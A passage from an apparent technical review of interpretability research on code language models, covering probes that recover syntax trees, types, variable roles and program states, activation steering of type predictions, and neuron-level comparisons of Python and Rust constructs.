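Small errors in the order can make much of the rebuilt tree wrong. Suppose the probe predicts (5, 2, 4, 1) for `price * 2 + fee`, with all labels correct. The largest value is now after `price`, so the rebuilt tree has a multiplication covering the entire expression and an addition covering `* 2 + fee`. Both are wrong, although only one pair of gaps is out of order.

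### How much of the tree comes back?

Hernández López and colleagues trained their probes on 20,000 functions per language from CodeSearchNet and tested them on 4,000 others. They counted a node as correct if its label, first token and last token were all right. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of real nodes that the probe found. The best layer is in brackets:

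| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, embeddings only | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CodeBERT, untrained layers | 0.37 (10) | 0.36 (11) | 0.47 (11) |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 (5) | 0.72 (5) | 0.81 (5) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 (4) | 0.72 (4) | 0.82 (5) |
| CodeT5, encoder | 0.70 (7) | 0.67 (6) | 0.78 (8) |
| CodeBERTa | 0.67 (4) | 0.65 (5) | 0.78 (4) |
| RoBERTa | 0.68 (5) | 0.66 (8) | 0.77 (5) |

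The version with untrained layers keeps CodeBERT's trained embeddings but gives the layers after them random weights. It scores about as well as the embeddings alone, so the trained layers add roughly 0.35 to 0.38 to CodeBERT's score. This gain is no larger for Go than for Python, so Go's higher scores seem to come from trees that are easier to predict rather than from better representations.

This is fairly strong evidence because the probe uses the hidden states of only two neighbouring tokens for each gap. If it correctly ranks the gap before a distant `else`, those two vectors must already contain information about the surrounding construct. Memorised functions can't explain most of the result either. The code models had trained on CodeSearchNet, but RoBERTa, trained on ordinary text, still scored well above the untrained layers.

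An F1 score of 0.75 doesn't show that the models contain the complete tree. About a quarter of the nodes are wrong or missing, and the study doesn't report for what share of programs the probe got the whole tree right. It also doesn't break down the errors by construct, so the probe might do well on short assignments and badly on nested loops.

Hernández López and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of all the models contain the most syntax. This fits the 12-layer models, whose best layers are between 4 and 8. But CodeBERTa has only six layers, so its best layers, 4 and 5, are towards the end.

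They also varied the size of the subspace from 8 to 512 dimensions. The probe did best with 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions and got worse with more. This drop comes partly from the probe's design, because a matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1 can't shrink irrelevant dimensions. As the subspace grows, information unrelated to syntax increasingly distorts the distances. Hewitt and Manning's probe doesn't have this constraint, and on English it stopped improving at a similar size. The tree information these probes use therefore seems to occupy few dimensions, but the exact number depends on the probe. Neither study tested whether removing the subspace makes the model's predictions worse.

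### Is the tree encoded non-linearly?

Anand and colleagues question whether linear probes suit code models at all. They used DirectProbe, which doesn't train a classifier. It groups hidden states into clusters that each contain only one label and whose convex hulls don't overlap. A cluster's convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all its points. The researchers then tested how well the clusters predict the labels of new points.

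If a linear classifier can separate the labels, one cluster per label is enough. But if the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) have label A, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have label B, the line between the two A points crosses the line between the two B points. The clusters would then overlap if each label had only one. Needing more clusters than labels is therefore a sign that no linear classifier can separate the labels.

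DirectProbe needed 9 to 15 clusters for five tree distances when one token in each pair was a Python keyword and the other was any other token. Anand and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntax non-linearly and that simple probes are insufficient.

Their detailed results support a weaker conclusion. When the second token was always an identifier, such as a variable or function name, several models needed exactly five clusters for the five distances. These include CodeGen, a left-to-right model with 3.7 billion parameters, and CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT at layer 5. Some of the extra clusters in other tasks are tiny. For data flow, the last layer of CodeBERT had four clusters for three labels, but the fourth contained only one of 3,600 pairs, and a single pair is hardly evidence of a non-linear encoding.

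Even the larger cluster counts don't contradict the structural probe's results, because DirectProbe groups the difference vectors $h_i - h_j$ themselves, while the structural probe measures their squared length after a linear map. If a model encoded tree distance perfectly as squared length, the structural probe would make no errors, but DirectProbe would still need extra clusters. For example, the difference vectors (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) both have a squared length of 3, but the point halfway between them, (1, 1, 0), has a squared length of 2. A cluster that contains both pairs at distance 3 would therefore also cover a pair at distance 2.

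Tree distance can therefore be non-linear in DirectProbe's sense and still be easy to recover with a linear map followed by squaring. The AST-Probe also squares a distance to predict $d$, so the same argument applies to its heights, but not to its labels, which come from ordinary dot products.

Anand and colleagues' more informative finding is about which relations the models encode poorly. In `if ready:`, the keyword and the variable are two steps apart, but in `if ready == done:`, they are three steps apart. A model that represents the difference should keep such pairs separate. The table gives DirectProbe's accuracy for keywords paired with identifiers, where guessing would be right 20% of the time:

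| Model and layer | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, layer 5 | 86% | 74% | 64% | 68% | 59% |
| GraphCodeBERT, last layer | 79% | 68% | 52% | 57% | 49% |
| CodeGen, last layer | 68% | 68% | 54% | 55% | 60% |

These results are well above chance, so the models encode something about these relations, but the errors are frequent enough to produce many wrong trees. Anand and colleagues go further and argue that the models can't infer how a program runs, because they don't distinguish the forms a condition can take. Imperfect distances don't establish this, because a model could represent the comparison at the `==` token or at the end of the line, rather than in the relation between `if` and a variable.

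They also report lower scores for larger models and for models trained further on a specific task. The models also differ in architecture, training data and objective, so size may not be the cause. Without results for the embeddings, it's unclear how much of each score comes from the tokens alone.

### Small models that receive the tree

A model doesn't necessarily retain the full syntax tree, even when the tree is its input. *DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) tested four small non-transformer models, two that detect duplicated code and two that write summaries or comments. Three receive syntax trees, and the fourth, FuncGNN, receives a graph of the order in which statements can run.

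The probes had to predict each node's position, its connections to other nodes and its label. Their accuracy was only 8% to 9% for AST-NN, one of the models that detect duplicates, and 14% to 42% for the two summarising models. For FuncGNN, it was 98.5% on connections, which the model needs for comparing graphs, but only 43% on positions and 39% on labels.

For the three models with trees, Majdinasab and colleagues then asked the simpler question of whether a node has any children. For AST-NN, the probes were right at least 97.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that such models keep only an abstract version of the syntax, which may be all that their tasks require. The percentages aren't comparable with the AST-Probe's F1 scores, because the researchers redefined $d$, $c$ and $u$ and asked for exact positions instead of an order.

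### Rebuilding trees from left-to-right models

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT date from 2020, whereas most current code models read from left to right. Tests that rebuild complete syntax trees from the hidden states of these newer models are hard to find. More recent work has mainly extended the tests on pairs of tokens or used the AST-Probe for other purposes. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) examines models that replace attention with a running summary of the input. It still tests pairs of tokens, looking for tree distances of two to six steps and for data-flow edges, some of which connect variables more than 1,000 tokens apart. *CoHalLo* (2025) predicts $d$, $c$ and $u$ from a model that detects errors in generated code, in order to locate those errors.

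Results from CodeBERT may not carry over to left-to-right models, which can't revise a token's vector when later tokens change the tree. After `price * 2`, the multiplication is the top node of the expression. If `+ fee` follows, the multiplication moves down one level, but the vectors for `price`, `*` and `2` stay the same. The AST-Probe could still rebuild this tree if the vector at `+` led to a large enough value for the gap before it. Heights are harder to predict when a construct is unfinished. At the equals sign of an assignment, the height of the assignment's node depends on an expression that the model hasn't read yet. $L_d$ compares all gaps in a program, including those in unrelated statements, so it would penalise the probe for lacking information that the hidden states can't contain. A fair test would compare only the gaps whose order affects the tree.

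Work on English offers ways to make such a test more detailed. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) rebuilds unlabelled trees with Hewitt and Manning's method and counts the links recovered for each grammatical relation. The same breakdown for code could show whether loops are harder to recover than assignments. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* also uses the Polar Probe, which extends the structural probe to predict the type and direction of each link. But both methods work with trees whose nodes are all words. In a program's syntax tree, loops and assignments are nodes without a token of their own, so a probe for code has to infer them from the tokens they contain.

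## Where do types and the behaviour of variables become readable?

A variable's type and its role in the program often depend on several statements, and a parser can build a syntax tree without knowing either. Linear probes can predict both well from hidden states, and types are easiest to read around the middle layers. However, the results depend heavily on which token researchers probe, and changing these properties is much harder than reading them.

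### Types at a masked call

Gorgone and Carcassi generated the same programs in three forms, with 90,000 examples of each: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. Every program defines two functions and calls one of them, but part of the function's name is missing from the call. In unannotated Python, a program might look like this:

```python
def f_a(x):
    return x * 2.5

def f_b(words):
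    return len(words)

n = ["red", "blue"]
y = f_?(n)
```

Only `f_b` works here, because `n` is a list. The models receive the text on both sides of the gap, followed by a marker where they begin generating the missing part. The probes use the hidden state at that marker. The marker has the same embedding in every program, so any type information in its hidden state must have arrived through attention.

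One probe predicts which function belongs in the gap, a second predicts the type of the argument `n`, and a third predicts the type of the result `y`. The eight possible types are strings, Booleans, integers, decimals, and lists of each. The two type probes were most selective at layers 11 to 16 of 24 in SantaCoder, a code model with 1.1 billion parameters, and at layers 14 to 18 of 32 in Code Llama 7B.

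The table gives selectivity at the chosen layer. A selectivity of 84 corresponds to an accuracy of about 96%. Code Llama's 91 is the impossibly high figure mentioned earlier.

| Probe trained on → tested on | Argument, Code Llama | Argument, SantaCoder | Result, Code Llama | Result, SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java → Java | 87 | 87 | 91 | 83 |
| Annotated Python → same | 86 | 86 | 83 | 79 |
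| Unannotated Python → same | 84 | 85 | 44 | 40 |
| Java → annotated Python | 77 | 68 | 45 | 70 |
| Java → unannotated Python | 73 | 64 | 4 | 15 |
| Annotated → unannotated Python | 82 | 73 | 20 | 17 |
| Unannotated Python → Java | 47 | 73 | 45 | 53 |

Probes for argument types transfer well from Python to Java. A probe trained on unannotated Python works on Java in both models, though much better in SantaCoder. The two languages must therefore share at least part of the direction that encodes an argument's type.

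The result type, however, is declared right next to the gap in Java, as in `int y = f_?(n)`, and in annotated Python. A probe can do well on these programs if the model merely copies the declared type to the marker. That would explain the near-zero transfer from Java to unannotated Python, where there is no declared type to copy.

Only unannotated Python tests whether the models work out the result type, and the evidence there is weak. Selectivities of 44 and 40 correspond to accuracies of about 56% and 52%, far above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight types. But each program has only two candidate functions. If the hidden state contained both return types but not which function applies, a probe could reach about 50% by picking either one.

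The probes for the function itself support the same conclusion. With two options, the maximum selectivity is 50. Code Llama reached 50 on Java but only 12 on unannotated Python, and SantaCoder fell from 47 on Java to 4 on unannotated Python, which is close to chance. So the models carry the argument's type to the marker, but the probes give little evidence that they match it to the right function when they have to infer the functions' types from their bodies.

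Oddly, Code Llama's function probe trained on unannotated Python did better on Java (29) than on new unannotated Python programs (12). The probe apparently learned a useful direction, but the signal along that direction is clearer in programs that declare their types.

### When names contradict types

Gorgone and Carcassi also renamed every variable and function after a wrong type, so that an integer might be named `var_str`. The probes were trained on programs with random names, so they couldn't have learned to rely on names. If they do worse on the renamed programs, the misleading names probably changed the hidden states.

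Selectivity was lower, but most of the information was still readable. For argument types, selectivity fell by 12 to 23 points in Code Llama and by 9 to 17 in SantaCoder when the training and test programs were of the same kind. Probes did less well when tested on a different kind of program. Code Llama's Java probe dropped from 77 to 36 on annotated Python, even though those programs state the correct types.

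The errors were also systematic. SantaCoder's probe tended to mistake integers for decimals and Code Llama's did the reverse, while predictions for strings were fairly stable. On unannotated programs, probes often recognised a list but got the type of its elements wrong. Misleading names disrupted the probes more in late layers than in middle ones.

This is good evidence that type information is present at the marker, but the study covers only basic types and lists in short generated programs. Type information might be much harder to read for a class that inherits from another or a function that accepts several types. Gorgone and Carcassi do not claim that the models use the directions they found.

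### What a variable does

Two integers can have entirely different jobs. In `total`, the function that adds up a list of prices, `s` collects a sum and `p` takes each price in turn. Jorma Sajaniemi, who studied how people understand programs, described eleven such jobs and called them variable roles:

| Role | What the variable does |
|---|---|
| Fixed value | keeps its first value |
| Stepper | goes through a predictable series, such as 0, 1, 2 |
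| Walker | moves through a data structure |
| Follower | keeps the previous value of another variable |
| Most-recent holder | keeps the latest value read |
| Most-wanted holder | keeps the best value so far |
| Gatherer | combines values, as in a running total |
| One-way flag | switches once between two values |
| Container | holds elements that the program adds or removes |
| Organizer | holds elements that the program only reorders |
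| Temporary | holds a value briefly |

In `total`, `prices` is a fixed value, `p` is a walker and `s` is a gatherer. Vasson and colleagues wrote rules that assign these roles from a program's syntax, control flow and data flow, without running it. They applied the rules to 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and a little Ruby. About 1.7 million of the 3.5 million variables received at least one role, and three quarters of the labels were "fixed value".

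The labels contain errors. In a sample of 660 variables, 86% of the roles the rules assigned matched a human annotator's, but the rules found only 68% of the roles the annotator identified, and less than half of the most-recent holders. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so these rates don't apply to the whole collection. Still, some variables used as negative examples for a role probably do have it.

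To make the test hard, Vasson and colleagues paired each variable that had a role with a similar one that lacked it, in the same language and with the same kind of declaration. The main test has 4,238 such pairs. They report AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. They also used 1,698 pairs that each match an original program with an edited version in which the variable no longer has its role. For example, replacing `s = s + p` with `s = p` turns a gatherer into a most-recent holder.

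The ranges cover five general language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, averaged over roles and four layers per model:

| Predictor | AUROC on matched pairs | Original scores above its edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.906–0.913 | 81–88% |
| Probe on SAE reconstructions | 0.857–0.881 | 74–78% |
| Probe on 64 SAE features | 0.853–0.878 | 72–75% |
| Single SAE feature | 0.722–0.782 | 62–71% |

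A classifier that saw only the program text ranked the original first in 75% of the edited pairs. The probes on hidden states therefore capture information that such a simple classifier can't get from the text, but 64 SAE features don't. The probes rely little on variable names, since replacing the target variable's name with a neutral one lowered their AUROC by at most 1.7 points.

The single features also show that a plausible label can mislead. In Gemma 3 4B, the best feature for one-way flags had an AUROC of 0.949 on matched pairs but 0.354, worse than chance, on the edited programs. This feature's automatic description is "boolean data types". Flags are Boolean, so the feature detects them easily, but a variable can stop behaving like a flag and still be Boolean.

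Even the probes on hidden states are much better at ranking programs than at deciding whether a role is present. With thresholds chosen on separate data, they still classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the original scores 0.9 and the edited version 0.7, the probe ranks them correctly but classifies both as having the role. An edited program keeps the loop, the starting value and the other names that usually accompany the role, and these may be enough to keep the score high. So the probes seem to detect a mixture of the behaviour and the code that typically surrounds it.

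The averages also hide large differences between languages. The same probes, trained on all the languages together, had an AUROC for steppers of 0.972 in Python but only 0.682 in JavaScript.

### Why the variable's own token is a bad place to look

As described earlier, these probes did little better than chance at the variable's own name but worked well at the end of the statement. The edited pairs make the reason easy to see:

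```python
s = s + p    # original
s = p        # edited
```

If the rest of the program is the same, both versions are identical up to and including the first `s`, so a left-to-right model computes the same hidden state for that `s` at every layer. Any probe then gives both versions the same score, and since Vasson and colleagues count a tie as half correct, the result is exactly 50%. The result can rise above 50% only if an edit also changes something earlier, such as the condition that guards an assignment.

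By the end of the statement, the model has processed the expression and the hidden states can differ. For their main results, Vasson and colleagues inserted a new mention of the variable after the statement, such as `print(s)`. With this mention, the original came first in 86% to 92% of pairs at the second of the four layers. That is only somewhat better than at the end of the unmodified statement, so the added mention isn't essential.

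The same issue affects types. Gorgone and Carcassi could probe a single token successfully because the infilling format places the whole program before the marker. A left-to-right model that has only reached the `x` in `def f_a(x):` hasn't yet processed the function body, which reveals what type `x` must have.

### Following a program as it runs

Types and roles describe a variable over a stretch of code. A program's state is more specific because it is the actual values at one moment. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) tested whether a model can learn to track states that don't appear in its training data.

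A transformer with 350 million parameters was trained from scratch on 500,000 programs in a simplified form of Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. The simplified language has only five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training example lists five starting grids with their final grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its final grid. The training text doesn't include any intermediate grids. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

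While the model generated programs, Jin and Rinard executed them and trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a small neural network with one hidden layer, and 82.3% for one with two. During the second half of training, these averages rose along with the share of generated programs that were correct.

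One objection is that the hidden states may contain only the starting grid and a list of the instructions so far, and that the probe learns to execute those instructions itself. A more powerful probe would be better at this, which would also explain why the neural network probes beat the linear one.

To test whether the hidden states hold only a list of instructions, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean. They didn't use random labels, because those would remove the connection between instructions and program states. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In another, all five instructions get new meanings, so that "turn right", for instance, moves the robot forward. They executed the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes on the same hidden states. If the hidden states held only a list of instructions, a probe should learn the new rules as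 easily as the real ones.

It didn't. The drop in score for the current state was as follows:

| Probe | Left and right swapped | All instructions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.9 points | 10.1 points |
| One hidden layer | 2.3 points | 12.4 points |
| Two hidden layers | 1.7 points | 6.2 points |

Early in training, the model kept writing the same few programs, and probes scored well. They scored equally well in the control, where left and right were swapped, so those scores weren't evidence that the model tracked anything.

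The drops in the table support the view that the model represents something about the real states, but they are small compared with the scores. They may also overstate how much the model represents. Under the real rules, putting down or picking up a marker affects none of the three properties that the probes predict. When all instructions change, these two instructions become turns, so the probe has more changes to account for. The final grids also show where the robot ends up under the real rules but not under the changed ones, so a model that merely copied this information forward would give the original probe an advantage.

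Jin and Rinard also suggest that the model represents states it hasn't reached yet, but this is the weakest part of the evidence. Two instructions ahead, the strongest probe scored 77.3%, while assuming that the current state wouldn't change scored 75.6%. One instruction ahead, the probe did worse than this assumption (79.2% against 83.9%).

The study averages the hidden states over all layers before probing, so it can't show in which layers the program states become readable. It shows that next-token training can produce some tracking of program states, but its programs have no variables, loops or conditions, so it doesn't show whether code models track the variables in ordinary programs.

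### Readable before it is usable

For the values of variables, Chen and colleagues do provide a layer profile. As described earlier, they compared the first layer where a probe finds a program's one-digit answer with the first layer where patching also succeeds, meaning that the model can produce the answer from that hidden state without the code. They call the stretch in between "brewing". The table gives both points as a share of the model's depth, averaged over 16 models:

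| Task | Probe first correct | Patching also correct |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along unchanged | 10% | 52% |
| Arithmetic | 19% | 45% |
| Conditions | 17% | 50% |
| Nested function calls | 19% | 48% |
| Loops | 12% | 42% |
| Loops written out step by step | 16% | 43% |

Each average includes only the programs that reached that point. Lucky guesses are one reason for caution about the very early figures. Another is that when a program only passes a value along, the answer appears in its text, so an early probe only has to pick out the right digit.

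The later point also needs careful interpretation, because an undisturbed model can keep attending to the code. Chen and colleagues checked their patching results by leaving the program in place and blocking the question's attention to it after a given layer. The two methods gave almost the same curves, with a correlation of 0.978, but blocking, like patching, cuts off access to the code. Among programs that only pass a value along, 620 never reached the later point in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, yet the model answered 41% of them correctly. Patching can therefore miss answers that the model uses. For function calls, the model answered only 11% of such programs correctly, about what guessing a digit would give.

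Separating the two points is useful because models fail in different ways. With more arithmetic steps, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often reached a usable answer and then lost it. The share of such failures rose from 25% with two steps to 48% with four. With nested function calls, the answer more often failed to become usable at all. It became usable in about 79% of programs at a call depth of one, but in only 40% at a depth of three. In both cases, the layer where a probe first succeeded hardly changed, so a probe alone would have missed the difference.

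Interventions partly confirm this distinction. When the model had lost a usable answer, mixing the earlier hidden state back into a later layer restored the correct output in 48% of cases on average. When the answer had been readable but never usable, inserting the early hidden state into one of the last layers gave the correct output in 22% to 38% of cases, depending on the task. The same insertion left 84% to 100% of answers intact in programs the model had already solved. The early states therefore contain information that the model can sometimes use, but this information often needs more processing than it received in these programs.

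### Steering the prediction of types

A model can also have the information it needs for a type prediction and still get the type wrong. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, started with real Python and TypeScript files where two StarCoderBase models correctly filled in a missing type annotation. They then made edits that don't change the correct answer, renaming variables or types or removing other annotations, until the model made a mistake. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to a type that didn't exist.

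For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the difference between the hidden states before and after the edits:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_\ell(x_i^{+}) - h_\ell(x_i^{-})\right)$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ is a program the model got right, $x_i^{-}$ is its edited version, and $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at the last token, just before the prediction. Adding $v_\ell$ to the hidden state of a new edited program should push the model back towards the correct answer. This worked best in the middle and later layers, and the main results use layers 10 to 14 of the smaller model and 19 to 23 of the larger one.

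The models had got every test program wrong, so accuracy without steering is zero. These are the results for Python, with random vectors of the same kind as a control:

| Edit | 1B model, steered | 1B, random | 7B model, steered | 7B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 90% | 10% | 84% | 7% |
| Annotations removed | 48% | 20% | 49% | 11% |
| Variables renamed | 24% | 17% | 20% | 11% |
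| All edits | 36% | 16% | 50% | 10% |

Random vectors repair some predictions because the editing stopped at the first mistake, so many of these programs are close calls.

The steering vector is an average over many types, with at most 25 examples of each, so it can't contain the answer for a particular program. Yet adding it often leads the model to the right type. The model must therefore still have had the information it needed, at least when the edits renamed types. Lucchetti and Guha think that unusual code stops the model from identifying the task as type prediction, and that the vector restores this. On Python, vectors from TypeScript worked nearly as well as vectors from Python for renamed types (85% against 90%), but less well for all edits combined (27% against 36%).

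Renamed variables are the exception. Steering beats a random vector by only 7 to 9 points on them, and in TypeScript the smaller model gains only 3 points. This suggests that many of the original predictions depended on the variable's name. If the model had inferred the type from how the program uses the variable and merely failed to apply it, steering should have helped more. Misleading names also hurt Gorgone and Carcassi's probes, which fits this explanation, but the probes lost much less than the steering results would suggest.

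Lucchetti and Guha extended the work to five models in the 2025 version and found that steering was more effective than adding examples to the prompt. The 2024 results cover only programs that the model had got wrong, so they don't show whether the same vector would spoil predictions that were right.

### Steering roles breaks programs

Vasson and colleagues had three Gemma models write programs for MBPP while changing the hidden states along the directions of SAE features associated with five roles. They checked whether the role appeared or disappeared and, to measure any harm to correctness, whether the program passed its tests.

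Removing a feature often removed the role, but the program rarely worked afterwards:

| Model | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and program passed | Program had also passed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 | 13 |

Much of the effect may be damage to the program as a whole, since a program that breaks down completely also loses its gatherer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the gatherer feature lowered the share of correct programs by 33 percentage points. Changes after which the program still passed were only 1.3 to 3.7 points more common than with random features, and these differences could be due to chance.

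However, the test is demanding, because a program that needs a running total can pass without a gatherer only if the model finds another solution, such as Python's built-in `sum`. Even without intervention, the models passed only 33, 14 and 67 of the 121 tasks.

Adding a feature had less effect, and in Gemma 2 2B it produced the missing role in only 10% to 19% of cases. Sometimes it instead produced code that often accompanies the role. Adding the stepper feature, for example, raised the share of programs containing a `range` call by 20 percentage points, but a `range` call alone doesn't make a working stepper. This agrees with the probe results, which depended heavily on the code around a role.

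The contrast between roles and types probably comes partly from the task. A type annotation is a short answer, and Lucchetti and Guha changed the hidden state at one token, whereas a role has to fit the rest of the program, and Vasson and colleagues added the feature at every token the model generated.

They also tested directions from both probes and SAE features at the steering strength that produced the most working programs with the new role without lowering the share of correct programs by more than five percentage points. In ten of eleven combinations of model and role, the best strength was zero. In the remaining combination, each direction added the role to a working program in one of five tasks, and so did a random direction.

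## Do different models handle the same construct at the same depth?

Most of the studies described so far used their own programs, tasks and probes, so a peak at layer 5 in one and at layer 16 in another doesn't show that the models differ. A fair comparison needs the same measurement of the same constructs in every model. Piotr Wilam of University College London developed such a measurement in a series of papers in 2026. By this measure, two code models have neurons specific to fairly similar sets of constructs. But those neurons stand out about two thirds of the way through one model and only about a fifth of the way through the other, though part of that gap may come from the measurement itself.

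### From a `for` loop to a set of neurons

A model might react to a `for` loop because it recognises a loop, or merely because it has read the word `for`. Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, tried to separate these by finding the neurons that are active on real loops and then removing those that are also active on the bare keyword. The method has five steps:

1. Write many prompts that contain a `for` loop and vary the rest, including the names, the surrounding code and the built-in function or type that appears with the loop.
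2. Run each prompt through the model and record every layer's MLP output at the last token. Each number in that output counts as a neuron here.
3. Call a neuron active if its value is further from zero than a threshold, and keep the neurons that are active on most variations of a prompt.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass this test whichever built-in appears. This set, $A$, is the loop's circuit.
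5. Repeat the procedure with programs that contain the word `for` but no loop, such as `msg = "wait for results"`. This gives a second set, $B$.

The concept fraction is the share of the circuit that the bare keyword doesn't activate:

$$\text{concept fraction} = \frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

Here is an invented example with five neurons and a threshold of 0.5:

| Neuron | Loop over a list | Loop over a `range` | `for` in a string | `for` in a comment | Active on |
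|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | loops only |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | loops only |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | loops and keyword |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | some loops |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | keyword only |

Neurons 1, 2 and 3 form the circuit. The keyword activates only neuron 3, so the concept fraction is 2/3.

"Circuit" here means a list of neurons, without the connections traced in the work on brackets and docstrings. The subtraction is also imperfect, because a real loop has a colon and an indented body, which a string containing `for` lacks. A neuron that responds to any indented block could therefore be counted as specific to loops.

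### Constructs in a sparse Python model

*CSP-Atlas* uses an eight-layer model from OpenAI's work on sparse transformers. Wilam tested 43 syntax constructs and 63 built-in names, such as `len` and `ValueError`, in 1,276 combinations with 50 prompts each. All 106 constructs and names had a non-empty circuit at every setting. The concept fraction can be computed only when a keyword or name can also appear outside its normal role, so it covers 24 constructs and 34 built-in names.

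The table gives the average concept fraction at the lowest threshold, with layers numbered from 0. The six single-statement constructs are `import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`:

| Layer | Six single-statement constructs | 18 other syntax constructs | 34 built-in names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
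| 3 | 23.1% | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 23.4% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 17.6% | 6.1% | 2.6% |

Only the six single-statement constructs peak at layer 5. The other syntax constructs peak at layer 6 and the built-ins at layer 4, although the differences between neighbouring layers are small.

At the highest threshold, the concept fraction at layer 5 rises to 62.5% for the six constructs and 58.2% for the other 18, but is zero for built-ins. The circuits of the six constructs contain only 16 neurons in total, ten of them specific to a construct, so one or two more or fewer would change the 62.5% considerably. The circuits of the other 18 contain only 55.

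Wilam points out that the contrast with built-ins is partly a result of the method. A built-in's circuit contains only neurons that are active in every construct where the built-in appears. If `print` has a different effect inside a loop than inside a condition, this intersection removes the difference and leaves mostly the response to the name.

The fraction also depends on how consistently a neuron must be active. At the lowest threshold, the average for syntax constructs is 1.6% if a neuron must be active on 20% of the variations and 8.3% if it must be active on 80%. The 80% rule also shrinks the keyword set. A neuron active on 60% of the keyword prompts no longer counts as a keyword neuron, so it can count as specific to the construct.

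When Wilam grouped constructs by the neurons they share, the six single-statement constructs formed one cluster at layer 3. At later layers they no longer formed a single cluster, but they stayed closer to each other than to other constructs. `break` and `import` have very different meanings, so Wilam suggests that the model organises constructs by their computational structure, in this case the lack of a nested body. That can't be the full explanation, because `return` also needs no nested body but isn't one of the six.

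### Two languages in two models

In July 2026, Wilam applied the method to Python and Rust in two dense models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. *What, Where, and How* covers 58 Python and 57 Rust concepts, including Python's built-in names and Rust's types and traits (sets of operations that a type supports).

The two models rank the concepts similarly. The Spearman correlation between their concept fractions is 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. Wilam concludes that the language and the prediction task largely determine which constructs get circuitry of their own. The average fractions show where the models agree and where they don't:

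| Group | Python, Qwen | Python, DeepSeek | Rust, Qwen | Rust, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module keywords and similar simple statements | 0.314 | 0.144 | 0.294 | 0.264 |
| Other syntax | 0.090 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 0.213 |
| Built-ins, types and traits | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.185 |

Built-ins make up 34 of the 58 Python concepts and have low fractions in both models, so much of the Python correlation may simply reflect the difference between built-ins and syntax. Within syntax, only Qwen has much higher fractions for the six simple statements than for the other concepts. The Rust correlation is better evidence of detailed agreement because the three Rust groups have similar averages.

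The prompts could also produce some agreement by themselves. If the loop prompts look very different from the keyword prompts, almost any network might give loops a high fraction. Running the same prompts through models with random weights would show how much of the correlation arises this way. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) later included such a control for a third model, OpenCoder-1.5B. With random weights, the model's responses to two sets of prompts that differed only in their surroundings still had a cosine similarity of about 0.71, versus at least 0.98 after training.

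Rust has more construct-specific circuitry than Python in both models. Its average fraction is 2.9 times as high in Qwen and 2.1 times as high in DeepSeek. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax. But the averages compare Python's built-ins with Rust's types and traits, which are very different. If we compare only the two syntax groups, the ratios fall to about 1.7 and 1.5. The gap is still large for some constructs, such as `return` (7.2 times) and `for` (5.1 times). Python's `import` is the exception, with a higher fraction than Rust's `use`.

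The models differ most in the depth at which the concept fraction peaks. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the peak is at around layer 19 for Python and 17 for Rust. In DeepSeek, which has 32 layers, it is at layers 6 to 7 for both languages.

### Neurons that two languages share

The same study paired seven Python constructs or groups of constructs with Rust equivalents and measured how many construct-specific neurons they have in common. The sharing fraction divides the overlap by the size of the smaller set:

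| Pair | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 0.525 | 0.340 |
| Branching | 0.517 | 0.271 |
| Return | 0.503 | 0.177 |
| Type definition | 0.434 | 0.146 |
| Loop control | 0.330 | 0.289 |
| Module import | 0.250 | 0.129 |
| Function definition | 0.149 | 0.038 |

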